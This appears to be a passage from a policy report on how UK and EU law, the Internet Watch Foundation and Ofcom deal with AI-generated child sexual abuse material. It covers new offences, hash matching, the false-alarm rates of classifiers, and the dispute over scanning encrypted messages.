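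The Act also closes a gap in the law on "paedophile manuals", which are written guides to abusing children. The existing offence didn't cover guides to making pseudo-photographs or prohibited images, so guides to making AI CSAM were legal to possess. In 2023 the IWF described the gap as a low priority but easy to fix.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force that June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under the Act's commencement section, different ministers have to bring the others into force.

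| Provision | Who starts it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI tools, England and Wales | Secretary of State | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| AI tools, Northern Ireland | Northern Ireland's Department of Justice | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| AI tools, Scotland | Scottish Ministers | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| Manuals, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Secretary of State | Not in force in late August 2026 |
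| Manuals, Scotland | Scottish Ministers | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | Automatic | In force since 29 April 2026 |

The government made at least one more commencement order in the autumn, but no announcement was found that any of the offences had come into force by early December. Possessing one of these models may therefore not yet be a crime under the new law.

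The testing scheme also depends on ministers. According to the Home Office, the Act lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess these image generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. The IWF expects to be one of the authorised testers, but no announcement was found that ministers had authorised any. Even when they do, the scheme will make testing lawful but won't require developers to test.

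As of March 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically against AI tools made to generate child abuse imagery, and the European Union was still negotiating one.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* already lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. This could eventually lead to duties on developers, and the regulator Ofcom could then fine companies that don't comply. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have published draft rules by then. However, the Act defines an AI service as an internet service, so the new duties could cover a tool like Grok but not a copy of Stable Diffusion running offline on someone's computer.

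## Detecting, sorting and blocking the images

When someone makes AI CSAM on their own computer and then shares it, the companies whose services carry it have a chance to find it. Their main tool is hash matching, which works well on copies of images that someone has already assessed, but not on newly generated images.

### From an assessment to a blocked upload

Hash matching works like this:

1. After an analyst or assessor grades a criminal image in IntelliGrade, the IWF adds the image's hash to its list.
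2. Member companies receive the list. It contains codes, not pictures, so they don't have to store illegal material.
3. When a user uploads a picture, the platform's software computes its hash in the same way and looks for it on the list.
4. If there is a match, the platform blocks the picture, and nobody has to look at it first.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A *perceptual* hash summarises what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets nearly the same hash. The software counts two hashes as a match if they are close enough, so it can catch what Ofcom calls "the same or similar versions of the image". A looser setting catches more altered copies but also blocks more innocent pictures.

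One assessment can therefore have a large effect. Sexton says in the IWF's *Tech R&D* that by working with its members the charity can have images "removed and blocked millions of times". The IWF also has a hash-matching tool for small businesses, which its *Image Intercept* page says detects known imagery.

A hash list blocks copies of images already on it, so it misses a newly generated image, even one showing a child whose other images the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) hashed years ago. Someone has to find, assess and hash the new image before any platform can block it, and by then the same model may have produced hundreds more. In its October 2023 report, the IWF asked whether mass quantities of AI images would "enfeeble hash lists". The list would remain as good at blocking photographs of abuse, which can circulate for years, but it would cover a smaller share of what people are sharing.

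### Two jobs for a classifier

A classifier doesn't need an earlier copy. It estimates from a picture's contents how likely the picture is to belong to some class, so it can flag an image that nobody has seen before. One possible job is to find unknown abuse imagery. Another is to tell AI-made images from photographs. The errors have different costs:

| What the classifier looks for | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
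| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown abuse imagery | A moderator looks at an innocent private picture, and its owner may lose an account or face a police report | The image stays online, and nobody looks for the child |
| AI-made images | Police put aside a photograph of a child who needs help | Police look for a child who doesn't exist |

The worst error an AI detector can make is probably to label a real photograph as AI-made, and offenders have a reason to encourage this mistake. By October 2023 police had identified the first offender who claimed that real images were AI-generated. They disproved the claim by checking the images against Britain's national Child Abuse Image Database, which already had records of them.

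Some image generators add hidden watermarks to their output, but the Internet Watch Foundation pointed out that people can remove them from AI images and add them to real ones. It also reported concern about a race between people building detectors and people training models to evade them. Thorn, the American child-safety organisation, had released a detection tool that it said was highly accurate, but a detector that works on one year's images may do much worse on the next year's.

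Even with a perfect AI detector, the police couldn't tell from the result whether there was a child to protect. AI CSAM includes altered photographs of real children, and an offender may know the child whose picture he altered.

### False alarms on a large platform

A classifier that is rarely wrong about any one picture can still be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. In an invented example, users upload 100 million pictures a day to a platform, and 1,000 of them are previously unknown abuse images. The platform's classifier catches 90% of the abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pictures.

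| | Uploaded in a day | Flagged by the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse images | 1,000 | 900 |
| Other pictures | 99,999,000 | 99,999 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,899 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If moderators took 28 seconds over each flagged picture, the average in the IWF's 2023 forum study, checking one day's flags would take about 785 hours, or 98 people working eight-hour shifts. A classifier with a tenth of the false-positive rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms a day.

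The platform could make the classifier stricter about what it flags, but it would then miss more abuse. If the platform acted on the flags without checking them, it would punish about 100,000 people a day for innocent pictures.

The same classifier would do far better on a suspect's computer, mainly because abuse images are common there and very rare on the platform. If 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures on the computer were abuse images, the classifier would flag 1,800 of them and only eight others. In practice it would do worse than this, because a suspect's collection is likely to contain many borderline images, which are harder to classify than holiday photographs.

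### Children who do not exist

On 18 July 2023, the IWF published a statement asking the prime minister to act on AI (IWF, 2023). In it, Sexton warned that if AI imagery became indistinguishable from real imagery, the IWF's analysts could waste time trying to identify and protect "children that do not exist", and "real victims could fall between the cracks".

Three months later, the Internet Watch Foundation reported a low risk that its analysts would refer a virtual child to the police. They refer a child only if they have identifying information, such as a name, school or region, which an AI image would normally lack.

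Sexton's worry and the report's finding are compatible, because he was talking about the time analysts take to examine images and the report covers what they send to the police. An analyst could lose a lot of time studying a picture, find nothing that identifies the child and make no referral. But the requirement does mean that few of these mistakes should reach the police.

The police can't protect themselves in the same way. Victim identification officers are there to investigate images of unknown children with no name or school attached. Police also see material that the IWF never does, such as encrypted chats and seized computers. The October report warned that investigators might face devices holding vast amounts of AI CSAM that a suspect had generated offline.

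Chris Farrimond of the National Crime Agency said in the July statement that AI content featured in only "a handful of cases" but that more of it could increase the time needed to identify real children. In October Ian Critchley, then the police chiefs' lead for child protection, said in the IWF's *Threat of AI-generated content* (2023) that victim identification officers were already feeling an impact, but he gave no figures. AI images were still only about 1% of the images the IWF confirmed in 2025, though the share on seized computers could be very different.

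The Internet Watch Foundation argued that a classifier doesn't have to be 100% effective to be useful. It could give each image a probability of being real instead of a yes-or-no answer, and police could start with the cases most likely to involve a child who needs protecting. A mistake would then delay a case instead of closing it. This is a good argument as long as officers reach the end of the queue. If they never do, a real child whose image scored low gets no more help than if the classifier had dismissed the case, so somebody should also check a sample of the low-scoring images.

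### What Sexton hoped for, and Ofcom's new rules

In his essay for the IWF's annual report on 2023, Sexton was more optimistic. He counted classifiers that detect unknown abuse imagery among AI's "positive opportunities", and described improvements to IntelliGrade. The system had started to record which images showed more than one child, and in 2024 assessors would be able to enter details of every child instead of only the youngest. According to the IWF, the change let it count another 70,898 children in 2024. Sexton hoped policymakers could use such data to understand which children offenders were targeting.

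His larger hope was that under the Online Safety Act, which had just become law, "any regulated platform" would block the images the IWF had hashed, "including AI-generated imagery". Hashing AI images is useful despite the limits of hash matching, because a reposted AI image is as easy to recognise as a reposted photograph.

The Act left much of the detail to Ofcom, which announced stronger rules on 16 November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). Pornography services will have to use hash matching, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). The rules bring Sexton's hope closer by extending hash matching to more sites, though not to every regulated platform.

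In another respect the rules go further than he did. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that large platforms will have to look for abuse material that nobody has hashed. This duty probably matters more for AI CSAM than the wider use of hash matching, since it could catch an image the first time someone posts it, but it covers only content that users share publicly. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027.

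Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" in automated detection only for child abuse images, and it dropped a plan to require similar tools for fraud. Even an accurate tool can raise many false alarms when it scans a large number of images, so the results will depend on how many people the platforms employ to check the flagged images.

Regulation has already changed what some companies do. *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*, from dig.watch, reports that two services under investigation redirected their users to another file-sharing platform. Ofcom then raised the matter with that platform's provider, which adopted perceptual hash matching. The case also shows how easily users can move between services, and a service with no interest in the British market could leave it.

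In the IWF's response to the November rules, its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, called hash matching "tried and trusted" and welcomed the duties on unknown material.

### Unknown images in European law

The IWF's chief executives, not Sexton, have made two demands of the European Union, one about what companies may look for and the other about what should be a crime.

In October 2023 Susie Hargreaves asked for the EU's planned regulation on child sexual abuse to cover unknown imagery as well as known imagery and grooming. A law limited to known images would let companies use hash matching but not classifiers, so they couldn't search private messages for newly made AI CSAM.

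The EU's temporary law allowing companies to scan messages voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026. In July, EU countries adopted a replacement that lasts until April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan messages voluntarily.

The permanent rules are still under negotiation. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) sets out the positions in a leaked German diplomatic cable from November. At least nine governments want to let companies scan for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images.

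Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament's negotiators want searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and to cover only known material. These limits would rule out most of what Hargreaves asked for. In March 2026, Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown images by only one vote, according to the campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer, quoted in an update to Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

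The IWF has had more success on criminal law. In *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), which the IWF published that same month, Kerry Smith called for an EU-wide ban on AI CSAM and the tools for making it, with "no exceptions". The ban would cover making, possessing and distributing the images, as well as instructions and fine-tuned models.

On 22 June 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal on a directive updating the criminal law, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026). Digital Journal's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reports that the directive will criminalise AI that produces child sexual abuse material. No announcement was found that the EU had formally adopted it by early December. Member states also have to write the directive into their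 own law, so how close it comes to a ban without exceptions will depend on the final wording and each country's version.

### The dispute over private messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company carrying it sees scrambled data, so it can't compute a useful hash of a picture or run a classifier on it. One way round this is *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's phone checks a picture before the app encrypts it. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the following year after criticism.

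Opponents say this scanning defeats the purpose of encryption, even if the encryption itself still works. In a 2021 paper, a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that it is in effect mass interception carried out on people's own phones and computers. The messaging service Signal has compared it to malware, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*. Whoever controls the list that a phone checks pictures against decides which pictures it detects.

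Others object to scanning people who aren't suspected of anything, whether or not encryption is involved. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) reports that Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion is incompatible with the rule of law even when companies carry it out voluntarily. Von Raumer wants searches to require concrete suspicion and a judge's order, cover only known material and leave lawyers' communications confidential. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the European Parliament, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

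The IWF replied in November 2025 that companies already use hash matching, that it works and that it protects people's privacy. This is a fairly good answer for known images on unencrypted services, because the software only checks whether a picture matches the list and reveals nothing else about a family photograph that isn't on it.

But the reply doesn't address the objection to putting a scanner on everyone's phone, which would apply even if the scanner never made a mistake. It also covers only known images, while the IWF wants companies to look for unknown ones too. That requires a classifier, which has to assess every picture and will sometimes send innocent ones to a stranger for checking. AI CSAM strengthens the case for classifiers because so much of it is new, but the privacy objection is also strongest against them.

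Britain has put off the decision. Ofcom said in November that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", and its new rules don't apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. In encrypted apps, a platform can instead judge a group by what outsiders can see, such as its profile picture or description. Ofcom acknowledged that even this could interfere significantly with privacy. Swirsky welcomed the approach.

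The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom a separate power to order a company to use accredited software to find abuse imagery, including in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for that software came into force in September 2026, but Martin reports that Ofcom hasn't announced accrediting any. Ofcom can't issue an order until a tool is accredited.

In the EU, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent rules. A leak on 1 December 2026 showed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning. Negotiators are due to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considers it far from certain that they will. If they don't, the temporary rules stay in force until April 2028, and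 encrypted messages remain exempt.
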